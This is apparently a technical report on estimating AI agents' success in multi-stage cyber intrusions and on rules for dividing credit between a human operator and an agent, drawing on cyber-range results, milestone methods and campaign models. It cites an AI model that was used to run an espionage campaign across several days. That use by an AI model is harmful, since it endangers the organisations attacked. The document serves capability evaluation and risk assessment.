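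Each full run then received two grades. Under the strict grade, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right value for every milestone, in the right order, and the right final answer. Under the other grade, only the final answer counted.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper end of its 97.5% interval | Full runs, strict | Full runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and rerun a program | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
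| Debug a program | 36% | 45% | 30% | 40% |
| Marathon pace | 18% | 23% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 67% | 75% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa | 32% | 40% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39% | 48% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales | 77% | 84% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci numbers | 25% | 33% | 27% | 29% |
| Volume of freon | 56% | 65% | 58% | 91% |
| Repeated doubling | 95% | 97% | 96% | 96% |

The method did well under strict grading. The rate from the full runs fell outside the interval for only one task, the first in the table. That rate comes from a single success in 100 runs, which could easily happen if the true rate were 0.3%.

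When only the final answer counted, the agent's success rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the milestone estimate was too low for all ten. The seven misses varied somewhat in size. For the marathon and Collatz tasks, the rate was only just above the interval, and 100 full runs can't measure it to within a percentage point or two. The misses were larger for the scavenger hunt and freon tasks, and the agent solved the scavenger hunt twice as often as the milestones predicted.

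Højmark and colleagues explain the gap by noting that the method counts only solutions that pass through every milestone in order, while an agent may find others. In the scavenger hunt, 33 of the 79 runs with the right final answer had failed strict grading. Some of these runs may have done the intermediate work but submitted it incorrectly, and the milestone method misses those successes too. The tasks were chosen to be highly sequential, which should suit the method, and the researchers expect larger errors on more complex tasks, such as debugging a large program, where a programmer can often fix the errors in several different orders.

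An intrusion is more like the large program than the scavenger hunt. For the operator who can sometimes reach the server without administrator rights, using prepared starts at the four stages would give an estimate of 0.054, but the correct value is 0.081.

Prepared starts can also make an agent look better than it is. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, reports in its description of the *CyScenarioBench* benchmark that models commonly do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or deal with errors their own actions caused. A starting state prepared by a human expert contains no such errors. Højmark and colleagues' experiment could not detect this problem because their later runs inherited whatever the agent had done before, so their result does not establish that milestone estimates are always too low. The estimates are probably too low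 for a network with many routes and an agent that leaves few problems behind, but they could be too high for a single narrow route and an agent that leaves many.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with agents from 2025 or 2026, or one on intrusions. Højmark and colleagues also tested having a human expert help the agent during the run, and this did worse. The section on hand-overs covers that kind of help.

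### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, publishes results from full runs on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for such tests. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network with about 20 computers in four sections. The attack on it has 32 steps and ends in control of the whole network. Another range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system and has a seven-step attack.

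A run on either range starts with the agent already inside the network but without login details. Even a full run of the range is therefore a prepared start for the intrusion, because somebody else has supplied initial access. It would leave out the stage at which the agent in the pump company example fails 95% of the time.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each run had a budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest of the seven, completed 9.8. Increasing the budget to 100 million tokens raised the number of completed steps by up to 59%. On the industrial range, the most recent models completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

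In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it finished in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. These runs had up to 100 million tokens, so the 22 steps should be compared with the 16 that Opus 4.6 averaged on the same budget. Comparing them with the smaller-budget figure of 9.8 would credit the newer model with progress that came from a bigger budget.

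AISI then tested a version of the same model saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing all 32 steps of The Last Ones on average, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. That range can't measure much further progress among models that nearly always finish it.

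### Reading an average of 22 steps

None of these publications gives a pass rate for each of the 32 steps. An analyst has to infer the probability of success at each stage from the average number of steps completed and the number of finished runs, but very different sets of probabilities could produce the same two figures.

Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard. For 30% of runs to finish, the probability of passing each step must be the 32nd root of 0.3, which is 0.963. A run's expected number of steps is the chance of passing at least one, plus the chance of passing at least two, and so on:

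0.963 + 0.963² + … + 0.963³² ≈ 18

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs, or 220 in total. The three complete runs account for 96 of those, so the other seven averaged nearly 18 each. If all steps were equally hard, those seven would have averaged about 12. This suggests that the early steps were easier for the agent than the late ones.

At the other extreme, the agent might always pass every step except one around the 18th, which it passes 30% of the time. That chain also gives 30% finished runs and an average of 22 steps. The difference matters for credit because an operator who did that one step for the agent would raise its success rate from 30% to 100% in the second chain, but only to 31% in the first.

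Some independent evidence suggests that the late steps are harder. AISI reported that the best run before Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps. It estimated at the time that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those 22 steps and 14 hours for the whole attack. If they were the first 22, they would take the expert an average of about 16 minutes each, and the remaining ten about 48 minutes each. AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours, so these times are rough.

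But ten runs are too few to rule out equally hard steps. If every step had probability 0.963, the average number of steps over ten runs would typically differ from the expected 18 by nearly four, so an average of 22 would not be surprising. The share of finished runs is just as imprecise. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, or a probability per step between 0.92 and 0.99.

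Comparisons between models have the same problem. If the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview were equally good and finished nine of their twenty runs between them, there would still be a nearly one-in-five chance of the later one leading by at least 6 to 3. The later checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. For GPT-5.5, The Decoder gave AISI's result on The Last Ones as 2 of 10, and AISI later gave it as 3 of 10, a difference of one run that raises the success rate by ten percentage points.

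The calculation with equal steps also assumes that a run ends at the first step the agent fails. AISI scores a run by the share of the 32 steps the agent completes (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). If an agent can complete a later step without completing an earlier one, the 22 steps it completed may not be the first 22 in the chain. Evaluators could settle this by publishing how many runs reached each step and how many passed it.

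More runs would help, and the tokens for them would not be very expensive. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at about $85. A hundred such runs would cost about $8,500, and if 30 of them succeeded, the interval would narrow to between 21% and 40%.

Even a thousand runs on The Last Ones would measure success on only one network. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes the success rate on a fixed set of tasks from the rate on a wider population of tasks, and evaluators have to estimate the two differently. The operator's 0.4 for lateral movement is a rate for a wider population. To estimate a comparable rate for an agent, evaluators need many networks more than many runs on one.

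### Where runs stop

A full run that stops early gives no information about the steps after it. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, the model got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the range. AISI pointed out that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Evaluators could have tested that separately by starting the model at the first industrial step.

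It can also be unclear why a model stopped. GLM-5.2, a model from June 2026 that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI notes that such records alone can't show whether a model lacks the technical skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A prepared start would help here too. If GLM-5.2 usually passed step 12 when it started there with a clean record, the length of the run would be the problem. If it still failed, the step itself would be too hard for it.

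Some runs stop only because the agent runs out of tokens. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no tested model could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A limit of 10 million would have made the last step look impossible, although some of those models could complete it with more tokens. Agents also need more tokens for tasks that take skilled humans longer, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest attacks first.

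The probability that an agent completes a late stage therefore depends on how many tokens it used on the early ones. An agent that uses 90 million of its 100 million tokens to gain administrator rights has little left for lateral movement. If evaluators give the agent a fresh 100 million tokens at every prepared start, they will measure a higher probability for lateral movement than a full run would show. They can avoid this error by giving each later run only the tokens the earlier run had left, as Højmark and colleagues did with messages. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at a range of budgets, since newer models usually make better use of large ones.

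### Networks without defenders

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders or defensive software, and an agent faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. For this reason, AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

A defender can end an intrusion at any step, so a small risk at each step adds up over a long chain. Suppose an agent finishes 60% of its runs on an undefended 32-step range, and a defender would have a 5% chance of noticing and removing it at each step. Only 19% of the otherwise successful runs would survive (0.95³² ≈ 0.19), so the agent would finish about 12% of all its runs. Evaluators can't simply apply a correction like this to published results, because the risk surely differs between steps and an agent that knew of the defender might work more quietly.

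Some ranges now include defences. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, has separate tasks for breaking into web applications and for moving through a company's internal network. It reports that agents could alter their attacks to get past defences on individual computers, but left warning signals when they did. It also reports large differences between runs of the same agent, another reason to distrust small samples. In the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that tests probably need people who can detect and counter the attack. They add that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A stage probability from such a test would therefore reflect both the agent and the particular defenders it faced.

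AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, imitates a partly defended company that does sensitive research. Its computers have automated protection, but nobody watches for attacks or responds to them. In December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that an unrelated fault did not interrupt. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly completed The Last Ones a few months earlier, failed every time. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, but the difference from the older model is too large to be luck.

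The Last Ones sets out an attack as a series of steps, but Zero Energy has no planted route, so the agents had to find their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. A run succeeds if it reaches the goal by any path, which avoids the error that Højmark and colleagues found. However, evaluators have no ready-made list of steps to count. They would have to work out the stages from the logs afterwards, and two successful runs might not share the same stages.

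Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits on the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and one Windows protection was off for technical reasons. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber defence agency, said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

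A set-up mistake also changed which stages the test covered. AISI had planned to test the whole chain, with the models starting outside the protected part of the network. But a misconfigured router let them reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no login details. The 23 successes therefore provide little evidence about whether the models could have got in by themselves.

AISI plans to test two starting positions in the next version, one outside the network and one inside. If an agent succeeded in 40% of runs from outside and 80% from inside, evaluators could estimate its chance of getting in at 0.4 / 0.8, or 50%. This estimate relies on the transport assumption, which here means that an agent that breaks in by itself then does as well as one that starts inside. With enough runs from both positions, evaluators could test that assumption on an intrusion by counting how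 many outside runs got in and how many of those went on to succeed. If 70% of all outside runs got in and 40% succeeded, the success rate after getting in would be 57%, well below the 80% from inside.

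## Repeated attempts and saved progress

The product of the stage probabilities is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Intruders who fail can try again, and a series of attempts at the same goal is called a campaign. The operator in the pump company example, working alone, has a 0.054 chance of succeeding per attempt. If she made ten attempts, each from the beginning and independent of the others, her chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.946¹⁰, or about 43%.

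This calculation assumes that she loses all her progress whenever she fails. But if she fails to get administrator rights, she may still control the employee's computer and can try again from there. If she keeps every stage she has passed, she needs an average of about nine attempts at individual stages to reach the server (1/0.9 + 1/0.3 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.4). If every failure sends her back to reconnaissance, she needs about 43, even though her chance of passing each stage is the same.

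The models of Murray and colleagues count attempts separately from the chance that each one succeeds, and they give every attempt the same chance regardless of any progress saved from earlier ones. An expert could account for saved progress only by raising her estimates for individual stages, which would give those stages credit for something that happened between attempts.

### Full reset and full retention

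Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues model a campaign as a chain of k milestones and a budget of B stage attempts. A success moves the agent to the next milestone. A failure uses up one attempt, and the model has different rules for how much progress the agent loses as well. Under full reset, the agent goes back to the first milestone, while under full retention it retries the same one.

Suppose the agent passes every milestone with the same probability p. Under full reset, it needs k successes in a row. Such a streak can begin at almost any of the B attempts and has probability pᵏ, so the chance of completing the chain is approximately

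full reset: Bpᵏ

Under full retention, the agent needs k successes anywhere among the B attempts. There are about Bᵏ/k! ways to choose which attempts those are, so the chance is approximately

full retention: (Bp)ᵏ/k!

Both formulas apply only when B is large, p is small, and completion is rare. The first requires Bpᵏ to be close to zero, while the second requires Bp to be close to zero, which is a much stricter condition. Within these limits, doubling the budget doubles the chance of completion under full reset, but with four milestones it multiplies that chance by 16 under full retention.

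Here are the exact chances of completing four stages within a budget of 40 stage attempts, when each attempt has a 10% chance of success. The middle row is for an agent with one save point, after the second stage.

| What a failure erases | Chance of completing all four stages |
|---|---|
| All progress | 0.33% |
| Progress since the last save point | 4.8% |
| No progress | 57.7% |

The product of the stage probabilities is 0.01% in every row. The approximation for full reset gives 0.4%, close to the exact figure. The approximation for full retention gives 10.7, an impossible probability, because Bp is 4 here, far from zero. The exact figure for full retention, 57.7%, is the chance of at least four successes in 40 independent tries.

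Save points also change which stages hold an intruder back. If each try at the last stage succeeds 10% of the time and she can retry it 40 times from a saved position, she passes it with probability 98.5%. An agent that passed it on half its tries would have a stage ratio of 5 and would save her time, but it could raise her chance of passing within 40 tries by at most 1.5 percentage points. A stage that looks like the bottleneck in a single attempt may therefore hardly affect the outcome of a long campaign.

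### Targets that change after a failure

How much progress an attacker loses after a failure depends partly on the target. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes stateful environments, which keep a memory of past actions, from non-stateful ones, which an attacker can restore to their original condition or copy. A login page that locks accounts after several failures is stateful, while a program that the attacker studies on her own computer is non-stateful because she can start again as often as she likes.

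A reset can therefore hurt or help the attacker. In the chain model it takes away her progress, but in a non-stateful environment she can reset the target herself to remove the consequences of her mistakes. One intrusion can include both kinds of environment, for example if she prepares her tools at home and then uses them on a company's network.

Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt in a stateful environment. This is harsher than full reset, which lets the agent start again with the same chances as before. Real networks probably fall between the two. A company that notices a failed intrusion may remove the foothold and make the next attempt harder, but if it notices nothing, the intruder keeps her foothold.

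### Credit for keeping a foothold

Suppose an agent makes every stage attempt in the 10% example, and an operator only preserves the team's progress after each failure, by making sure that a foothold survives until the next session and that the agent starts from it. She performs none of the four stages, so a table of who did which stage gives the agent all the credit. The stage ratios don't show her contribution either, because each attempt succeeds 10% of the time with or without her.

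Yet the team would complete only about 3 campaigns in 1,000 without her, compared with about 577 with her. By the same reasoning as in the password example, at least 574 of those 577 successful campaigns would have failed without her. The agent was needed too, since nobody else attempted the stages. But the table would badly mislead an analyst who wants to know what the team could do without her.

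The benefit of the operator's work to keep a foothold appears only when the model includes later attempts. In a chain that describes one attempt, a "keep the foothold" stage only adds another possible point of failure, because multiplying by another probability can never raise the product. If she keeps the foothold 90% of the time, the product falls from 0.01% to 0.009%.

Some evidence suggests that agents could benefit from such help. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests whether agents can establish lasting access to a computer after someone has broken into it, separately from whether they can break in. Current agents did this unreliably across its 203 core tasks, and the computers' built-in defences lowered their success further. The benchmark measures only this step, so the importance of lasting access to a campaign still depends on how much progress a failure would erase without it.

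The agent can also save progress. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that its model Claude kept track of operations over several days, so they could resume without the human operators reconstructing what had happened. To divide credit for a campaign, an analyst therefore needs to know who attempted each stage, what progress survived each failure, and who preserved it.

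### Notes between attempts

A foothold changes where the next attempt starts. Notes can do the same, for example by recording a password that still works, but they can also raise an agent's chance of passing a stage by helping it avoid an earlier mistake. If notes raised the chance of passing each stage from 10% to 20% throughout a campaign of 40 stage attempts, the chance of completion under full reset would rise from 0.33% to about 4.7%. Unlike a foothold, such notes would affect the stage ratios, but whoever attempted the stages would get the credit for the improvement, and the person who wrote the notes would still get none.

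It is less clear how much notes help in practice. Wei and colleagues tested an openly available model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, on security puzzles from a competition for high school students. They compared plain retries with retries in which the model first reviewed its last failure and rewrote its own instructions. The informed retries solved more puzzles than the same number of plain ones. They also did best of the five ways of improving the agent tested on a budget of eight hours on one high-end chip, which cost less than $36. The largest gains under that budget were more than 40% over a baseline success rate of 58%.

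Results from other tasks are weaker. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) had agents retry software bugs after a failed fix, with different kinds of records of the failed attempt. Across 181 failures, success rates were somewhat higher with every kind of record, but none of the improvements was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A lesson written by the model showed no advantage over the raw transcript on the tests that reveal the bug. The study was too small to settle whether there is a modest benefit, since it estimates that detecting effects below about ten percentage points would require more tasks.

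Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, added notes to two systems for penetration testing, in which testers attack a network with its owner's permission. The notes listed what the agent had already examined. They did not improve outcomes in either system, and in the older one they nearly tripled the time the model spent reasoning in each cycle. In the stalled runs of the older system that the researchers could review, the agents usually had the information they needed but did not turn it into a plan. However, the notes began empty in every run, so the experiment tested memory within one attempt and provides little evidence about carrying knowledge from one attempt to the next.

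The case for crediting a saved foothold is therefore stronger than the case for crediting notes. If a foothold survives and the stages before it are hard, it is guaranteed to provide a large benefit because later attempts can skip those stages. Notes help only if the agent can use them, so evaluators have to measure their benefit by running the same campaign with and without them.

### Ten failures at each of four stages

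Whether progress is reset or retained between attempts also affects what evaluators can conclude from an agent that always fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a result that Phuong and colleagues had published using the milestone method. The task, "Implement paper", had four milestones and was not an intrusion. Two early Gemini models each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues had estimated the chance of success in one complete attempt at less than 1 in 2,700.

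The reanalysis estimates how many stage attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. It considers every set of success probabilities for the four stages that would give at least a 2.5% chance of forty failures in a row. Among these sets, the chance of four successes in a row is highest when each stage has an 8.8% chance of success, which gives about 0.006%.

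Under full reset, a streak of four successes can begin at any of the first B − 3 of B stage attempts, so the chance of completion is at most (B − 3) × 0.006%. This stays below 1% for up to 169 stage attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185. Under full retention, the limit is only 10. Cautious bounds alone do not explain the gap, because an agent that kept its progress and had an 8.8% chance at every stage would have a better than 99.9% chance of finishing within 169 attempts.

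Extra testing helps far more under one rule than the other. The next table shows how many stage attempts can be made while the same method still guarantees a risk of at most 1%, again with four stages and 97.5% confidence. The figures for full reset use the simpler bound.

| Failures at each stage, with no successes | Full reset | Full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
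| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Each time the evaluators double the number of failed runs, the limit under full reset grows by a factor of 11 to 15, while the limit under full retention roughly doubles at best. Even with 160 failures, 40 at each stage, they can't rule out a 1% risk from an agent that keeps its progress and makes 40 stage attempts.

Like the clean-sheet limit in the previous section, all these limits require that the agent cannot bypass the milestones and that prepared starts are no harder than the states it meets in use (the transport assumption). A target that becomes more alert after each failure doesn't violate the transport assumption, because the agent's chances only fall. The assumption can fail if the agent learns from its failures or if a hidden common cause affects several attempts at once. The paper is a preprint dated 30 October 2026, and the proof behind the figure of 185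 has not been formally verified.

Evaluators can't tell from the test record what a failure would erase, because they set up a fresh starting state for every run. They could test this separately on a cyber range by letting the agent fail, leaving the network as it is, and checking in the next session which footholds and passwords still work. Without active defenders, though, such a test would probably overstate how much progress survives.

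## Rules for dividing credit among stages

Once an analyst has a success probability for every stage, with and without the agent, she can divide the credit for a single attempt using any of at least five rules. The rules give different answers even with the same probabilities.

The example for all five rules is a new team at the pump company. The team's agent takes over initial access and lateral movement, and the operator keeps reconnaissance and privilege escalation.

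| Stage | Who does it in the team | Operator alone | Team | Stage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Operator | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Initial access | Agent | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Privilege escalation | Operator | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lateral movement | Agent | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 |
| All four stages | | 0.054 | 0.216 | 4 |

Out of 1,000 attempts, the team succeeds in 216 and the operator alone in 54. The agent's help therefore adds 0.162 to the probability of success, or multiplies it by four.

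### Counting the work

The simplest rule is to count each party's work in the log. The agent did two of the four stages, so it gets half the credit. Suppose the log of one successful attempt also records 1,000 commands, 900 of them from the agent, and 18 hours of work, two of them the agent's. The agent's share is then 90% by commands and 11% by hours. The shares differ so much because the agent works fast. If a later version did the same work in one hour instead of two, its share of the hours would drop to 6%, although it would be more useful to the team.

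None of these counts depends on how hard a stage was to complete. Suppose the agent had taken reconnaissance and privilege escalation instead, and had passed them as often as the operator does. It would still have done half the stages and might still have issued most of the commands. But the team would have succeeded in 54 of 1,000 attempts, no more than the operator would alone.

Counting does measure labour, which matters because an operator who hands over two stages has more time for other targets. But the time she saves depends on how long she would have spent on those stages without the agent, which the log can't show. If they would have taken her 40 hours, a complete intrusion would take her 56 hours alone and 16 with the agent. If every attempt takes that long and her time is the only limit, she could make 3.5 times as many attempts with the agent. Each is also four times as likely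 to succeed, so she would have 14 times as many successes, even though the agent accounts for only 11% of the logged hours.

Public reports on real intrusions often give the AI's share of the work, and a reader should check whether it is a share of stages, commands or hours.

### The first or the last step

A second rule gives all the credit to whoever took the first step or, in another version, to whoever took the last. In the example, the operator gets the credit under the first version because she did the reconnaissance, and the agent gets it under the second because it reached the server. The first-step version generally favours whoever picks the target, who in a team is usually the operator, while the last-step version favours whoever works deepest inside the network.

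Neither version uses the stage probabilities, and a small change to the chain can reverse the result. Suppose the analyst adds a final stage for copying out the drawings, and the operator does it herself with no chance of failing. The probability of success is still 0.216, but under the last-step version all the credit moves from the agent to the operator.

The rule gives odd results for failures too. Of the team's 1,000 attempts, 100 stop at reconnaissance, 360 at initial access, 270 at privilege escalation and 54 at lateral movement. If blame goes to whoever was working when an attempt failed, the agent is responsible for 414 of the 784 failures. Most of those are at initial access, where the agent doubled the success rate. Privilege escalation is harder for this team, but more attempts stop at initial access because more attempts reach it. An analyst who applied the rule to both successes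 and failures would conclude that the agent caused every success and most of the failures.

Who started an intrusion can still matter for intent or responsibility, but it is not evidence of who supplied the ability to carry it out.

### Stage ratios

The third rule divides the fourfold increase rather than the work. Let hᵢ be the operator's conditional success probability at stage i when she works alone, and tᵢ the team's. The probabilities of end-to-end success are

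P_H = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₙ

P_T = t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ

Dividing the second by the first gives a product of stage ratios:

P_T / P_H = (t₁/h₁) × (t₂/h₂) × … × (tₙ/hₙ)

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

log(P_T / P_H) = log(t₁/h₁) + log(t₂/h₂) + … + log(tₙ/hₙ)

A stage's share of the credit is its term in this sum divided by the total. In the example, the ratios are 1, 2, 1 and 2, so log 4 = 0 + log 2 + 0 + log 2. Initial access and lateral movement each get half, and the other two stages get nothing. The base of the logarithm does not affect the shares.

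The logarithms are necessary because ratios multiply rather than add. In this example 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2, but two ratios of 3 would make success nine times as likely, not six. If the agent tripled the chance of initial access and doubled the chance of lateral movement, the shares would be 61% for initial access and 39% for lateral movement.

Under this rule, raising a stage's success probability from 0.01 to 0.02 earns as much credit as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8. That is reasonable for a chain, since either change would double the probability of end-to-end success. Splitting a stage into smaller ones also doesn't change its total credit (see the section on drawing stages).

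Murray and colleagues use this scale because their models multiply factors together. They apply it to the tactics and to broader factors such as the number of attackers. Some of these factors fell when attackers used AI, so their shares are negative.

Suppose the agent also lowered the operator's chance of success at privilege escalation from 0.5 to 0.25. Her overall chance of success would then only double, to 0.108. In base 2, the logarithms for the last three stages are 1, −1 and 1, which add up to 1, so the shares of the uplift would be 100%, −100% and 100%. Murray and colleagues instead divide each logarithm by the sum of the absolute values, which gives 33%, −33% and 33%. These figures are easier to compare across models, but 33% no longer means a third of the uplift.

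The rule cannot be applied if the operator has no chance of succeeding at some stage. Suppose she could never get into the network by herself. Then h₂ and P_H are both zero, and the stage ratio and its logarithm are undefined. An analyst could replace the zero with a small number, but initial access's share of the credit would then depend on that arbitrary choice. With 0.01, the stage ratio is 60 and the share is 86%. With 0.001 the share is 90%, and with one in a million it is 95%.

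Economists have the same problem with outcomes such as earnings, which are zero for some people. Many replace log(Y) with a similar function that is defined at zero, such as log(1 + Y), and read the result as a percentage change. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, prove that if a treatment changes how many people have an outcome of zero, this method can produce an effect of any size, depending on the units. They also took published papers that used one such function and multiplied the outcome by 100, as in a switch from dollars to cents. In half of the papers, the estimated effect changed by more than its original size. No other replacement would solve this, because a percentage change from zero is undefined.

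One alternative that Chen and Roth suggest is to express the average gain as a percentage of the average without treatment, which here means without the agent. This can be calculated for a group of attackers as long as some of them can pass the stage alone. Suppose that, working alone, ten operators in a hundred get in with probability 0.3 and the other ninety never do, but with the agent all of them get in with probability 0.6. The average rises from 0.03 to 0.6, a ratio of 20. But the ratio is 2 for the ten skilled operators and undefined for the other ninety, so the ratio of 20 doesn't apply to anyone in the group. Chen and Roth also suggest reporting the two kinds of change separately, which seems better for intrusions. The analyst would then say that the agent makes initial access possible for ninety operators and doubles the chance of it for the other ten.

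An operator who fails every recorded attempt at a stage may still have some chance of succeeding. If she fails 20 times out of 20, her chance could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. An agent that raises it to 60% could then have multiplied it by as little as 4.3. Some zeros are real, though. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant, where they would set both the number of attackers and the number of attempts at zero without AI. They say choosing realistic values for the case with AI is a different problem from estimating a relative change.

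### Removal effects

The fourth rule starts from the team and removes the agent from one stage at a time. If the operator does initial access herself and the agent still does lateral movement, the probability of success is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.108, which is 0.108 lower than the team's 0.216. If the agent does initial access and the operator does lateral movement, the probability is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.108, so the drop is the same.

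The two removal effects add up to 0.216, more than the total uplift of 0.162. To see why, suppose the agent passes a stage whenever the operator would have, and also in some cases where the operator would have failed. The team's 216 successes in 1,000 attempts then fall into four equal groups.

| Where the success needed the agent | Successes | Lost if the operator does initial access | Lost if the operator does lateral movement |
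|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| Initial access only | 54 | 54 | 0 |
| Lateral movement only | 54 | 0 | 54 |
| Both stages | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Total | 216 | 108 | 108 |

Removing the agent from either stage loses the 54 successes in the fourth row, so each removal effect includes them. Adding the two effects counts them twice, which makes the sum 54 larger than the uplift. This double counting occurs whenever an agent improves two necessary stages, because some successes need both improvements. The sum equals the team's total of 216 only because both stage ratios are 2.

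The double counting is worse when nobody replaces the missing contributor. The intrusion fails if any of the four stages is skipped, so each stage has a removal effect of 0.216, the team's full probability of success. The four effects add up to 0.864, four times that probability.

Alternative routes have the opposite problem. The operator had two independent ways into the company, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.125, which gave her a combined chance of 0.3. Removing the first route lowers that chance by 0.175, and removing the second lowers it by 0.1. These losses add up to only 0.275 because both routes would have worked in 25 attempts out of 1,000, and in those attempts removing just one makes no difference.

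A removal effect is still the right measure for someone who can change only one stage. If the agent's developer stopped it from helping with initial access, the team's successes would fall by 108 in 1,000. A safeguard at lateral movement alone would also prevent 108. Together the two would prevent 162, so the second safeguard would add only 54.

The effect also exists when the operator's own chance is zero. For stage i it equals

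P_T × (1 − hᵢ/tᵢ)

which is simply P_T if hᵢ is zero. If she could never get in by herself, taking the agent out of initial access would cost the team its entire 0.216.

An analyst can also remove the operator. If the agent took over privilege escalation but passed it with a probability of only 0.1, the team's probability of success would fall from 0.216 to 0.043. That loss of 0.173 is greater than the loss from removing the agent at either of its stages. The stage-ratio rule gives the operator no credit for privilege escalation because it compares the team with the operator working alone. Comparing the team with the agent working alone would give her a ratio of 5 at that stage. An analyst dividing credit between the two therefore has to consider both removals.

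*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies a related rule for sharing blame among cooperating decision-makers. When a group performs worse than it could have, the rule blames each member for the improvement it could have made if only its own behavior had changed. The paper shows that the total blame can exceed the improvement the whole group could have made, and that the rule can assign very little blame when members need to change together.

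The second problem appears in a chain of necessary stages when the analyst starts from the operator alone and adds the agent at one stage. Adding it at either initial access or lateral movement alone raises the chance of success by 0.054. These gains sum to 0.108, which leaves 0.054 of the uplift unassigned. If the operator had no chance at either stage, adding the agent at only one would gain nothing, so neither stage would get credit, although adding it at both would raise the chance of success from zero to 0.216.

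Under this rule, a member who improves while the others stay the same never receives more blame for it. Triantafyllou and colleagues find that not every method that adds up correctly has this advantage. Removal effects have a similar property in a chain, since a higher success rate for the agent at its stage always increases the effect there. They are therefore safe to use individually, as long as nobody presents them as shares of a total.

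### Importance measures in reliability engineering

Engineers have worked on almost the same problem since the 1960s. They want to know which components matter most to a machine's reliability, so they can decide what to improve or inspect first. A machine that works only if every component works is called a series system, and it has the same mathematics as a chain of necessary stages.

The mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum published the classic measure in 1969. Rausand's *Component Importance* describes it as the rate at which a system's reliability changes when one component's reliability changes and the others stay fixed. In a series system, this rate is the product of all the other components' reliabilities. For an intrusion, it is therefore the chance that all the other stages succeed, which is also the chance that the outcome depends on the stage being measured.

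| Stage | Birnbaum importance, operator alone | Birnbaum importance, team | Agent's removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Initial access | 0.180 | 0.360 | 0.108 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.108 | 0.432 | 0 |
| Lateral movement | 0.135 | 0.270 | 0.108 |

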